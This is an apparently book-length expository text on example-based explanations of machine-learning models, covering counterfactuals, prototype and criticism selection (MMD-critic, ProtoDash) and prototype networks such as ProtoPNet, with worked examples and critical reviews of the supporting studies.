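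In nearly all of 20 widely used datasets, fewer than 1 percent of the pairs of cases on opposite sides of the boundary were good. Counting slightly different numerical values as matches did not help much. These figures probably overstate the shortage for some queries, because a query needs only one good partner. In the blood-alcohol dataset, 1.5 percent of 19 million pairs were good, which is about 285,000 pairs, or an average of at least 30 for each of the 9,291 cases. The good pairs may be concentrated on a few common profiles, though, so a drinker with an unusual profile could have none.

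Generated counterfactuals avoid the shortage. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe the standard method, Min-Edit, which adjusts a copy $x'$ of the query to minimise

$$\bigl(b_t(x')-p_t\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_1$$

Here $b_t(x')$ is the model's probability for the desired class $t$, and $p_t$ is the target probability. The first term moves the prediction towards the desired class, and the second keeps the changes small and few. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

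This formula does not penalise an impossible $x'$. A refused applicant might learn that an income of a million dollars, or a different gender, would have secured the loan. With images, the counterfactual can differ from the original by a few pixels that nobody can see. Some methods add a second neural network to keep the output realistic, but they can fail to produce a counterfactual at all. One of them, Revise, produced none for 22 percent of handwritten digits in an earlier test. Poché and colleagues also object that such methods use one model to explain another. As a compromise, Keane and Smyth propose taking a good pair already in the data and applying the same pattern of differences to the new query.

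Which kind is better depends on the reader. A developer should want to know when an invisible change flips a prediction, because that is an important fact about the model. A cardiologist can do little with a trace that no heart would produce, and would find a real recording more useful even if it is farther away.

### What people draw and what they learn

Delaney and colleagues tested whether machine-made counterfactuals resemble those that people make. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. The students saw each digit with the wrong label and the right one, then edited the image to help the network label it correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest possible changes. Four methods, including Min-Edit and Revise, produced counterfactuals for the same digits.

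Three of the four methods made much smaller changes than the students did, even the students told to edit as little as possible. The students' images were also more typical of the correct class. The network's estimated confidence in that class averaged 0.94 for the students' images and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the four methods. A pilot with five people and 30 rough drawings had similar results. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the methods altered a few pixels or failed to produce anything.

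Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to typical members of the other class, but their evidence for a preference is weaker than that because nobody in the study chose between explanations. The students were also asked to help the program, which gave them a good reason to draw an unmistakable 5 regardless of what they thought a good explanation looks like. The comparison used the average of all the students' edits to each image, which may have made the human versions look more typical than the individual drawings were. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that the smallest change is the one people find natural.

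Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested another alternative to the single nearest point, the interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature. For example, a house might have a lower predicted price with a living area anywhere from 95 to 105 square metres. In their online experiment, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with a model's help. Some received no explanation, while others received feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed what would lower the predicted price by 50,000 euros.

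Among participants who could see the model's prediction, those who were also shown intervals estimated the true price better than those given no explanation. Point counterfactuals and importance scores had no significant effect. Röber and colleagues describe intervals as superior to the other explanations, but the differences between the types of explanation were not significant either. In the next part of the experiment, participants had to guess what the model would predict for new houses, which is a more direct test of whether they understood it, and none of the explanations helped.

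Participants with intervals also chose more often to let the model make the estimate, but this effect disappeared when the experimenters hid three of the ten features. Relying on the model was often sensible, because it tended to make smaller errors than the participants did. The experiment did not vary the model's accuracy, so it cannot show whether intervals would help people notice when the model is wrong.

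### One stretch of boundary

Contrast cases add information that typical cases cannot. The nearest unlike neighbour gives an upper limit on how far the query is from a different prediction, and an a fortiori case shows that the prediction holds for at least one case closer to the boundary. But both describe only the area around one query. Suppose the drinking model was trained on very few people who drank for more than eight hours, and it predicts "under" for all such people. Someone who drank 20 units in nine hours would get a dangerously wrong answer. The contrast cases for the original query, at 8 units in 2 hours, would still be B and C, so they would not reveal this fault.

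A contrast case could be revealing for a person inside that pocket. If the nearest unlike neighbour drank 20 units in seven and a half hours and was "over", a careful reader would ask why another hour and a half made so much difference. But the contrast case appears only after someone submits a query from the pocket, so searches for unknown failures have to start from something other than a single prediction.

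The model mistakes the heart patient's rare form of the disorder for normal, and it also calls the ten training recordings of that form normal. A search for a different *prediction* therefore skips those ten and returns a recording of the common form, which doesn't help the cardiologist see the notch that the model missed. A search for a different *label* would probably return one of the ten, since they are the closest recordings labelled "disorder". The cardiologist would then see a trace that has the notch and that the model also called normal. This trace would not settle the diagnosis, because a healthy patient's recording could retrieve it too, but it would show the cardiologist what to look for.

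## Summarising a class with prototypes and criticisms

Prototypes and criticisms don't require a query, unlike similar cases and contrast cases. A developer can select a few dozen recordings to represent the 1,000 heart recordings labelled "disorder" and look for surprises before using the model on a new patient.

Selecting prototypes is a form of compression, in which a few real cases stand in for many. The oldest common method, k-medoids, looks for the set $S$ of $m$ cases that minimises the total distance from every case to its nearest prototype:

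$$\min_{|S|=m}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j\in S}\ d(x_i,x_j)$$

Every case counts equally in this sum, as it does in a classifier's average loss. Suppose all the prototypes so far show the common form of the disorder. Another prototype of the common form could shorten the distance for up to 990 recordings, while one of the rare form would shorten it for only ten. The rare form gets the next prototype only if the average reduction for its ten recordings is more than 99 times the average reduction for the 990. That can happen if the rare form looks very different, but it is unlikely if the only difference is a small notch.

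### The objective of MMD-critic

The best-known method for selecting both prototypes and criticisms is MMD-critic, which Kim and colleagues introduced. It measures similarity with a kernel, a function that takes two cases and returns a high value if they are alike. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\right)$$

The kernel equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as the distance between cases grows. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. The average kernel value between a point and a set of cases measures how densely the set fills the area around that point.

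The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two sets of cases in this way. It is small if both sets are dense in the same places. Jitkrittum (2017), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of slides about the paper, gives the squared discrepancy between $n$ cases and $m$ prototypes with indices in $S$:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

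The first term does not depend on the prototypes. Minimising the discrepancy is therefore the same as maximising

$$J(S)=\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first part of $J$ rewards prototypes that are close to many cases, and the second part penalises prototypes that are close to each other.

There are more than $10^{49}$ ways to choose 25 prototypes from 1,000 recordings, so MMD-critic uses a greedy search. It tries each remaining case as the next prototype, adds the one that gives the highest $J$, and repeats until it has $m$ prototypes, without ever removing one it has already chosen.

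Greedy search comes with a guarantee if $J$ has two properties. Adding a prototype must never lower it, and each addition must bring less the more prototypes there already are, which mathematicians call submodularity. The search then reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. However, the condition that ensures both properties is extremely strict. As Jitkrittum states it, the similarity between any two different cases must be no more than

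$$\frac{k^*}{n^3+2n^2-2n-3}$$

where $k^*$ is the similarity of a case to itself. For 1,000 recordings, that is about one billionth of $k^*$. A kernel that meets this condition treats every pair of recordings as unrelated, so no recording can represent another. The developers of Xplique, a software library that includes MMD-critic, write that the Gaussian kernel meets the requirement. Jitkrittum's version is more careful: for a given number of cases, some value of $\gamma$ will meet it. In practice, users of MMD-critic should treat greedy search as a heuristic that often works well.

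### A worked example with ten cases

Suppose ten cases fall into groups of six, three and one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the similarity be 1 between cases in the same group, including a case and itself, and 0 between cases in different groups.

If one prototype comes from the group of six and the other from the group of three, they are similar to six and three cases respectively, so the closeness term is $\frac{2}{10\times 2}\times 9=0.9$. When the two prototypes are compared with each other, each is similar only to itself, so the redundancy term is $\frac{2}{4}=0.5$ and $J=0.9-0.5=0.4$.

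| Prototypes from the groups of six, three and one | Closeness | Redundancy | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.200 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The first three rows are the best sets of one, two and three prototypes, and greedy search finds all of them. The third prototype comes from the group of six again, even though the single case still has no prototype. MMD-critic selects prototypes to match the proportions of the data, and two from the largest group and one from the next match them better than one from each group. With distances of 0 within a group and 1 across groups, k-medoids would choose the single case as its third prototype, because a second prototype from the group of six would not shorten any distance.

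The best set of four prototypes scores only 0.425, so adding a prototype can lower $J$. The strict condition on the kernel rules this out.

### How large a group must be to get a prototype

The same simplified kernel leads to a general rule for two groups. Let $s$ be the smaller group's share of the data and $q$ its share of the $m$ prototypes. The objective becomes

$$J=s^2+(1-s)^2-2(s-q)^2$$

so the best set is the one whose $q$ is closest to $s$. If the smaller group has no prototype, the gap is $s$. If it has one, the gap is $\lvert s-1/m\rvert$. The second gap is smaller when $1/m<2s$, so the group gets a prototype only when

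$$m>\frac{1}{2s}$$

The rare form makes up 1 percent of the recordings labelled "disorder", so it gets a prototype only if the developer asks for more than 50. With 25 prototypes, MMD-critic would always leave it out. A random sample of 25 recordings would do better, including it about 22 percent of the time.

This threshold comes from a calculation for an idealised kernel, not from an experiment. Real recordings differ within each form, and the threshold also changes when there are more than two groups. In the ten-case example, the single case should get a prototype under the rule once there are more than five prototypes, but the best set is certain to include it only when there are at least seven. The approximate threshold is still useful because few people will look through 50 recordings for each class.

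### Scoring the criticisms

MMD-critic finds criticisms by comparing the density of the data with that of the prototypes at each case. The difference is the witness function:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

The prototypes under-represent the area around $x$ when $f(x)$ is positive and over-represent it when $f(x)$ is negative. With the simplified kernel, $f(x)$ is the share of the data in the case's group minus that group's share of the prototypes. For the best three prototypes in the ten-case example, $f(x)$ is 0.6 − 0.667 = −0.067 in the group of six, 0.3 − 0.333 = −0.033 in the group of three, and 0.1 − 0 = +0.1 for the single case. MMD-critic searches for the largest absolute values, so the single case becomes the first criticism.

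A group with no prototype scores its full share of the data, so larger missed groups score higher. Among the 1,000 recordings, each of the ten rare ones would score 0.01 if the developer asked for 50 prototypes or fewer. A single recording spoiled by a loose electrode and unlike any other would score only about 0.001. This ranking suits a search for rare forms, because ten similar recordings that the prototypes miss are more likely to reflect a real pattern than one odd recording.

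Because the absolute value ignores sign, a common recording could appear as a criticism when the prototypes represent its form too heavily. If all the prototypes show the common form, its recordings score 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, while those of the rare form score 0.01. With only two groups, the scores are always equal and opposite. A display should at least show the sign of each score.

To avoid a page of near-identical criticisms, the method adds a term that rewards diversity. It selects the set $C$ that maximises

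$$\sum_{l\in C}\lvert f(x_l)\rvert+\log\det K_{C,C}$$

Here $K_{C,C}$ is the table of similarities between the criticisms. If there are two criticisms, each with similarity 1 to itself and $c$ to the other, the determinant is $1-c^2$. The term is the logarithm of this determinant, so it is 0 when $c$ is 0 and falls without limit as $c$ approaches 1.

In his slides, Jitkrittum asks what would happen without this term. The formula suggests the term makes a large difference. Two rare recordings with a similarity of 0.9 would incur a penalty of 1.66, while each has a witness score of only 0.01. Even a similarity of 0.1 adds a penalty of about 0.01, which cancels the whole score. After the first criticism, the search will therefore favour almost any case unlike those already chosen, including isolated ones. The cardiologist would probably see one recording of the rare form among several unrelated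 oddities, with nothing to show that nine others resemble it. Listing the number of close neighbours beside each criticism would help.

Kim and colleagues also applied the method to photographs of two dog breeds. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. These photographs are unusual, but nothing about them suggests that a classifier would misclassify them.

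Whether a case counts as a prototype or a criticism also depends on the number of prototypes. With the simplified kernel, a recording of the rare form can be a criticism when there are 50 prototypes and become a prototype when there are 51, even though the data and the model are the same.

### The pilot study and its reviewers

Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes by classifying handwritten digits, giving each new digit the class of its nearest prototype. The error rate was similar to or lower than that of k-medoids and another selection method, and it fell especially quickly as the first few prototypes were added. The test did not use the criticisms.

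The evidence for criticisms came from a pilot study with four participants. In each question, participants saw six groups of animals from one species, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to choose the group that a new image belonged to. Everyone worked under all four conditions, and the three small selections contained the same number of images.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
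|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20 points | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41 points | 1.04 |
| Random sample | 55% | 38 points | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 33 points | 1.86 |

Participants did no better with all the images than with a small random sample, which suggests that a good selection can be more useful than a large one. The benefit of adding criticisms is much less certain. The study had only 72 scored answers. If these were spread evenly over the conditions, the gap between 87.5 and 75 percent amounts to about two answers. Participants were also slower with criticisms than with prototypes alone. Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and planned a larger one.

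The task also did not involve a model's predictions. Participants had to work out which group an image really belonged to, so the pilot tested how well they understood the data.

In the reviews NIPS published with *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016), one reviewer objected that the experiments included no outlier-selection method, even though choosing criticisms looked like outlier selection. The reviewer called the baselines "straw-men" because they select only prototypes. Another reviewer suggested that participants might have done just as well with criticisms chosen at random.

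Both objections to the experiments seem right. The witness function differs from a typical outlier score because it ranks a group the prototypes miss above an isolated case, but the pilot cannot show that this difference helps anyone. Randomly chosen criticisms would be a particularly useful baseline, because they would separate the benefit of the witness function from that of seeing more varied images. In slides for a talk about the method, Kim and colleagues listed as future work experiments with people comparing the method with outlier methods.

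A third reviewer thought the paper described a method for finding examples on which a model performs badly, but MMD-critic's formulas don't include a model's predictions or errors.

### Giving prototypes weights

MMD-critic leaves out small groups partly because every prototype counts equally. A single prototype among three represents a third of the data, which is far too much for a group that makes up a tenth of it. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, removed this restriction by giving each prototype $j$ a weight $w_j$ of zero or more. If $\mu_j$ is the average similarity of case $j$ to the data, the method maximises

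$$\sum_{j\in S}w_j\mu_j-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j\in S}w_iw_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$$

At each step, ProtoDash adds the case with the highest value of

$$g_j=\mu_j-\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,k(x_i,x_j)$$

and then recalculates all the weights. This value is a weighted version of the witness function, so the next prototype is always the case that the current ones under-represent most.

In the ten-case example, the first prototype comes from the group of six and has a weight of 0.6. The values of $g_j$ are then 0 for the group of six, 0.3 for the group of three and 0.1 for the single case. The second prototype comes from the group of three with a weight of 0.3, and the third is the single case with a weight of 0.1. Together, the three weighted prototypes match the data exactly. With the same simplified kernel, the rare heart disorder would first appear as the second prototype instead of the 51st.

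Real data would be less favourable to the rare form because the common form varies. If the existing prototypes leave some of that variation unexplained, the remaining common cases may have values of $g_j$ above the rare form's 0.01. A small group may still be passed over for larger ones, but it no longer has to be big enough to warrant a full share of the prototypes.

ProtoDash also works with a wider range of kernels than MMD-critic's guarantee covers, but its own guarantee is weaker. On a large retailer's customer data, it ran more than three times as fast as another version of the algorithm, with almost the same accuracy.

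Prototypes can come from a different dataset than the one they represent. To build training data for a model that predicts customers' spending, Gurumoorthy and colleagues used ProtoDash to select about 1.5 million of a retailer's regular customers to represent the members of its loyalty programme. They showed the 100 with the highest weights to experts, who reported that 83 had joined the programme the following year. In a test on handwritten digits, the target set contained images of only one digit, while the pool of candidates contained all ten. ProtoDash selected almost only images of the target digit, whereas MMD-critic's selection did not depend on the target.

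This could help find more examples of rare cases that someone has already identified, but not discover a rare form that nobody has noticed. For example, a hospital could use its ten rare recordings as the target and search another hospital's archive for cases that represent them.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues define criticisms as the cases farthest from the prototypes or those with the lowest weights. In the ten-case example, the single case would therefore be both the third prototype and the obvious criticism. Gurumoorthy and colleagues compared their criticisms with MMD-critic's only by eye, on images of digits, and judged theirs better because the 0s their method chose looked more badly written. This is some evidence that the method finds badly written digits, but it isn't evidence that criticisms help people understand a model.

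### Bringing the model into the selection

Nematov (2024), in *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability*, criticises methods of this kind as unfaithful to the model because they generate prototypes from the data and the true labels. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, list MMD-critic and ProtoDash among methods that are interpretable by design, not those that explain an existing black box. A network can make prototypes part of its reasoning by learning them during training and comparing each input with them, but neither MMD-critic nor ProtoDash does this.

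Nematov's criticism applies to the standard use of these methods, but a developer can involve the model by using it to measure how similar examples are. For example, Xplique can run MMD-critic on a network's embeddings. *TraNCE* (2025) uses MMD-critic to select training images that illustrate the concepts an image network has learned.

Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest*, measured similarity using the model's own structure. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts an input through a series of questions into a final group called a leaf. Two cases are similar if they often end up in the same leaf. Yampolsky and colleagues selected prototypes with k-medoids or by looking for dense areas, and used this similarity in the witness function to find criticisms, which they call critics. They kept the function's sign and took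 only the highest values, so a case that the prototypes over-represent could not become a critic.

Prototypes based on the forest's similarity were a better guide to the true classes than those based on ordinary distance. When each new case received the class of its nearest k-medoids prototype, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.55 to 0.68 on a credit dataset and from 0.33 to 0.55 on data about investment funds. These scores do not measure how often the prototypes indicate the forest's own predictions.

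Yampolsky and colleagues also compared outlier scores, which are high for cases with little similarity to the rest of their class. The table gives the average scores for k-medoids prototypes and the matching critics.

| Dataset | Prototypes | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19.5 | 93.9 |
| Blood alcohol | 14.5 | 123.9 |
| German credit | 64.1 | 316.4 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The criticisms were much more unusual than the prototypes on the first three datasets, but only slightly more unusual on the digits. Some difference was likely because both the choice of criticisms and the outlier score depend on similarity. One prototype per class was enough to classify nearly every digit image, so criticisms probably had little to add. The funds data had the largest gap, with scores of 40 for prototypes and 5,105 for criticisms, and the criticisms revealed a group of funds that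 were closer to other categories than to their own.

Yampolsky and colleagues say that critics highlight areas where the model may not generalise well. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a high outlier score does not show that the forest misclassified a case. To find that out, someone has to compare the forest's predictions on the critics with the true labels.

Nematov proposes to involve the model more directly. His planned method first explains many individual predictions with training examples, then links the predictions that share examples and selects prototypes from the resulting network. The prototypes would represent patterns in the model's explanations, so their quality would depend on that of the explanations.

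Even with a model's embedding, the summary depends heavily on which cases are included. Suppose again that the heart model has not learned to recognise the notch, so the embeddings of the ten rare recordings are scattered among those of the 9,000 normal ones. If a developer summarises all 10,000 recordings together, the prototypes of normal recordings will also appear to represent the rare ones, and the witness function will be close to zero for all ten. If the developer summarises only the recordings the model classifies as "disorder", the ten rare recordings will not be included.

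If the developer instead summarises the 1,000 recordings *labelled* "disorder", the ten rare recordings are far from the other 990 in the embedding, and each scores between 0.001 and 0.01, depending on how similar the ten are to one another. This makes them plausible criticisms, although a nearest-neighbour search in the same embedding did not find them. If the display also shows the model's prediction for each criticism, the cardiologist will see a recording with a known disorder that the model classified as normal.

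A list of the model's training errors would include the same ten recordings and would not depend on a kernel or a diversity term. It would also include every noisy recording of the common form that the model got wrong, so the ten could be hard to spot. Criticisms are most useful when the model classifies a rare form correctly, because an error list then omits that form, and a developer may still want to test the model on more cases like it.

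## Models that decide by comparing inputs with learned prototypes

A prototype network learns its prototypes during training and computes every prediction from the input's similarity to them, so it does not need a separate method such as MMD-critic to select them. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, for images. Its prototypes represent image parts, such as a bird's head or wing. An explanation can therefore mark a region of the query and show the training patch that it matched.

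### How ProtoPNet works

ProtoPNet classifies an image in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds an embedding of one patch of the image.
2. For each prototype $p_j$, a vector of the same length as a patch embedding, the network measures the squared distance to all 49 patches and converts it into a similarity score. It keeps only the highest score:

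$$g_j(x)=\max_{z\,\in\,\text{patches}(x)}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

3. For each class $k$, it multiplies the scores by class weights and adds them up: $s_k=\sum_j w_{k,j}\,g_j(x)$.
4. A function called softmax turns the class totals into probabilities that add up to 1.

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when a patch matches a prototype exactly. As the distance grows, the similarity falls towards 0.

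Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its embedding and its prototypes together by minimising the usual classification loss plus $\lambda_1\,\text{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$, where

$$\text{Clst}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2,\qquad \text{Sep}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2$$

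Here $z$ ranges over the patches of training image $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for that image's class. The cluster term, Clst, pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of its own class. The separation term, Sep, is negative, so minimising it pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes.

The second stage replaces each prototype with the closest patch embedding from any training image of its class:

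$$p_j\leftarrow\underset{z\,\in\,Z_k}{\arg\min}\ \lVert z-p_j\rVert_2$$

where $Z_k$ contains every patch of every training image in class $k$. After this projection, each prototype is the embedding of a real patch that a person can look at. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only a little, correct predictions with a wide enough margin stay the same. The third stage adjusts the class weights and pushes those between a prototype and other classes towards zero, so that the network relies mainly on evidence for a class and not on evidence against its rivals.

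Chen and colleagues trained the network on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each species. They built versions of it on six image networks. Adding the prototypes raised accuracy for two of the six and lowered it by at most 3.5 percentage points for the others.

### A prediction with three prototypes

Suppose a hospital builds a ProtoPNet for heart recordings, with short segments of the trace in place of image patches. It has three prototypes, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. A new recording gives these invented values:

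| Prototype | Class | Squared distance to the closest segment | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened spike | Disorder | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Long pause | Disorder | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Regular beat | Normal | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The totals are 5.54 for "disorder" and 1.10 for "normal", and softmax converts them into a 99 percent probability of the disorder. The cardiologist can look at the three matched segments and redo the addition.

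The main advantage of these models over ordinary networks explained after the fact is that the comparison is part of the computation, which answers Dodge's objection. A lower similarity to the widened spike would directly lower the score for the disorder. But only the arithmetic after the similarity scores can be inspected. The distances behind those scores come from the embedding, which is as hard to interpret as any other neural network's.

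A full-sized network also has far more than three prototypes. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained three designs on four datasets. They counted a prototype as active for an image if its similarity score was more than a tenth of the highest score for that image. On average, a bird photograph activated 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes.

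Showing only the ten most active prototypes can be fair if those ten determine the prediction. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, removed all but the most active prototypes and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. ProtoPNet needed relatively few prototypes to make the same prediction. ProtoPool, a later design in which classes share a pool of prototypes, did so only 39 percent of the time with 100 prototypes and 12 percent with ten, so showing ten would misrepresent most of its predictions.

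### Whether the matched patches look alike

A "this looks like that" explanation works only if patches that are close in the embedding also look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that patches close in the embedding can look different to people, and that patches that look alike can be far apart in the embedding.

In their first experiment, they added noise too faint for people to notice and tried to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the bird. In one example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's stomach more strongly than its head, although the network still identified the species correctly. They succeeded with at least one of the five most active prototypes in 99.5 percent of the images they tried on one network and 93 percent on another. Training on such noisy images reduced these rates to 34 and 27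 percent, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

The second experiment matters more in practice, because someone has to craft that noise deliberately. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the images of half the species, which left faint artefacts. Three networks trained on this data classified 80 to 82 percent of test images correctly when images of the same species were compressed, but only 45 to 50 percent when none were. The networks had learned to use the artefacts, yet their explanations showed matching parts of birds. When the researchers compressed training images at random instead, accuracy on uncompressed images was 76 to 78 percent.

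The same problem could easily arise in a hospital if most recordings of the disorder came from one brand of machine. A segment might then match the "widened spike" prototype because of that machine's electrical noise. The cardiologist would see two spikes side by side and have no reason to suspect the noise. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this gap with a method for explaining the prototypes themselves.

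The region marked on the image can also mislead. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the image and draws a rectangle around the highest values. Davoodi and colleagues show a case where the high values lie on the background but the rectangle also includes the animal. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) reports that different ways of highlighting the same match produce patches that overlap the object to different degrees, so a prototype may seem to represent the bird under one method and the background under another.

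Davoodi and colleagues also asked people recruited online to judge the prototypes and matches of six prototype networks. Participants found 65.5 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes acceptable on their own, meaning that the marked region was a relevant part of the subject, but judged only 40 percent to be similar to the patches matched with them. The best of the six, TesNet, which makes the prototypes within a class perpendicular to one another, scored 95 percent on the first test and 43 percent on the second.

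In a third test, participants guessed which class the network had predicted and were right 96 percent of the time for ProtoPNet. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because each of the ten prototypes shown had a class number and a confidence level, so participants could find the answer by comparing the numbers without looking at the images. The test also included only predictions that those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce.

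### Whether a prototype represents one concept

A prototype can match heads in some images and wings in others. Its purity is the share of its strongest-matching patches, usually the top ten, that contain the most common body part. If six of the ten show a head and the other four show only a wing, the purity is 0.6.

*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for ProtoPNet and four models based on it, using the bird photographs. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and ProtoPShare merges similar ones. PIP-Net makes its prototypes compete for each patch and allows only positive class weights.

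| Network | Accuracy | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 0.44 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 0.13 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 0.35 |
| PIP-Net, same type of image network | 82.0% | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net, newer image network | 84.3% | 0.84 |

Accuracy does not reliably indicate purity, since ProtoPool has the highest accuracy in the table but the second-lowest purity. Much of PIP-Net's lead in purity comes from the newer image network it uses, which alone raised purity from 0.63 to 0.84.

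A prototype can score a perfect 1 for purity without representing a clear concept, for example if it matches ten heads of different colours and shapes. The measure also ignores weaker matches, which are the ones an unusual input is likely to produce. Schlinge and colleagues examined matches across the whole test set and found that prototypes in all three of their networks, including PIP-Net, usually covered several body parts. The original networks may do somewhat better, because Schlinge and colleagues had changed the training procedure, which made their versions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

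To achieve its higher purity, PIP-Net gives up part of ProtoPNet's appeal, because it has no stage that turns each prototype into a particular training patch. Its prototypes are output channels of the network, and the patches shown for each channel are the training patches that activate it most strongly. A channel's score is still part of the computation, but the patches are illustrations selected afterwards.

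### Prototype collapse

Ten prototypes for a class are of little use if they all respond to the same thing. Researchers call this prototype collapse. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that the standard classification loss causes it. Late in training, the loss can keep falling if the embeddings of each class move closer together and farther from other classes. In the limit, all the patches of class $c$ would converge on the class average $\mu_c$. The best position for every prototype of that class would then be the same:

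$$\lim_{t\to\infty}p_{c,k}^{(t)}=\mu_c\quad\text{for every prototype }k$$

Extra loss terms that discourage similar prototypes may not be strong enough to keep the prototypes of a class from coinciding. Jia and colleagues therefore require them to be perpendicular vectors of length one, which cannot coincide. Their network starts with ten prototypes per class and switches off unneeded ones, leaving three in use for most bird images.

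The model with the perpendicular constraint classified 88.4 percent of the bird images correctly, compared with 84.0 percent for ProtoPNet built on the same image network. Without the constraint, accuracy fell to 85.2 percent, and consistency, which measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part across images, fell from 76.8 to 65.0. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because the argument concerns a limit that real training may never reach and the constraint could help for other reasons.

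Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, measured collapse more directly by checking whether the prototypes of a class had their strongest match in the same cell of the grid. Their score is 0 percent if every prototype peaks in a different cell and 100 percent if they all peak in the same one. In their own network, the score ranged from 72 to 94 percent over five datasets and dropped to between 0.1 and 4.9 percent when they made the prototypes compete for each cell.

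This shows how severe collapse can be in that design, but it does not measure collapse in ProtoPNet. The improvement partly follows from the competition itself, which makes it hard for two prototypes to score highly in the same cell. Peaks in different places also do not guarantee different concepts. With the competition, consistency on the bird images was still only 50.5, compared with 28.3 for ProtoPNet and 71.2 for LucidPPN, which uses a separate model to find body parts. These scores depend heavily on the set-up. Jia and colleagues report 56.0 for ProtoPNet on the same dataset, so figures from the two papers should not be combined.

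When Carretero and colleagues removed both the competition and the step that keeps only the strongest match, consistency fell by ten percentage points but accuracy fell by only 0.6, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

### What happens to a rare case

ProtoPNet gives each class a fixed number of prototypes, which helps rare classes. A disorder with its own label gets ten prototypes even if the training set contains only a few recordings of it, but a rare form within a larger class isn't guaranteed any.

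In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 recordings labelled "disorder" have a small notch. The cluster term requires only one segment of each recording to be close to one prototype of the class. A recording with the notch can meet this requirement with any segment that it shares with the common form, so the notch does not need its own prototype. The classification loss creates more pressure to learn one if the network misclassifies the ten recordings, but they barely affect the average loss. Collapse makes this worse, because embeddings that converge on a class average lose the differences between forms of the same disorder.

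If no prototype represents the notch, the network may still predict the disorder correctly from other signs, but its explanation will leave out the most distinctive sign. Or it may match the patient's ordinary beats with the "regular beat" prototype and predict "normal". Those matches would be as convincing as the neighbours that retrieval finds for this patient.

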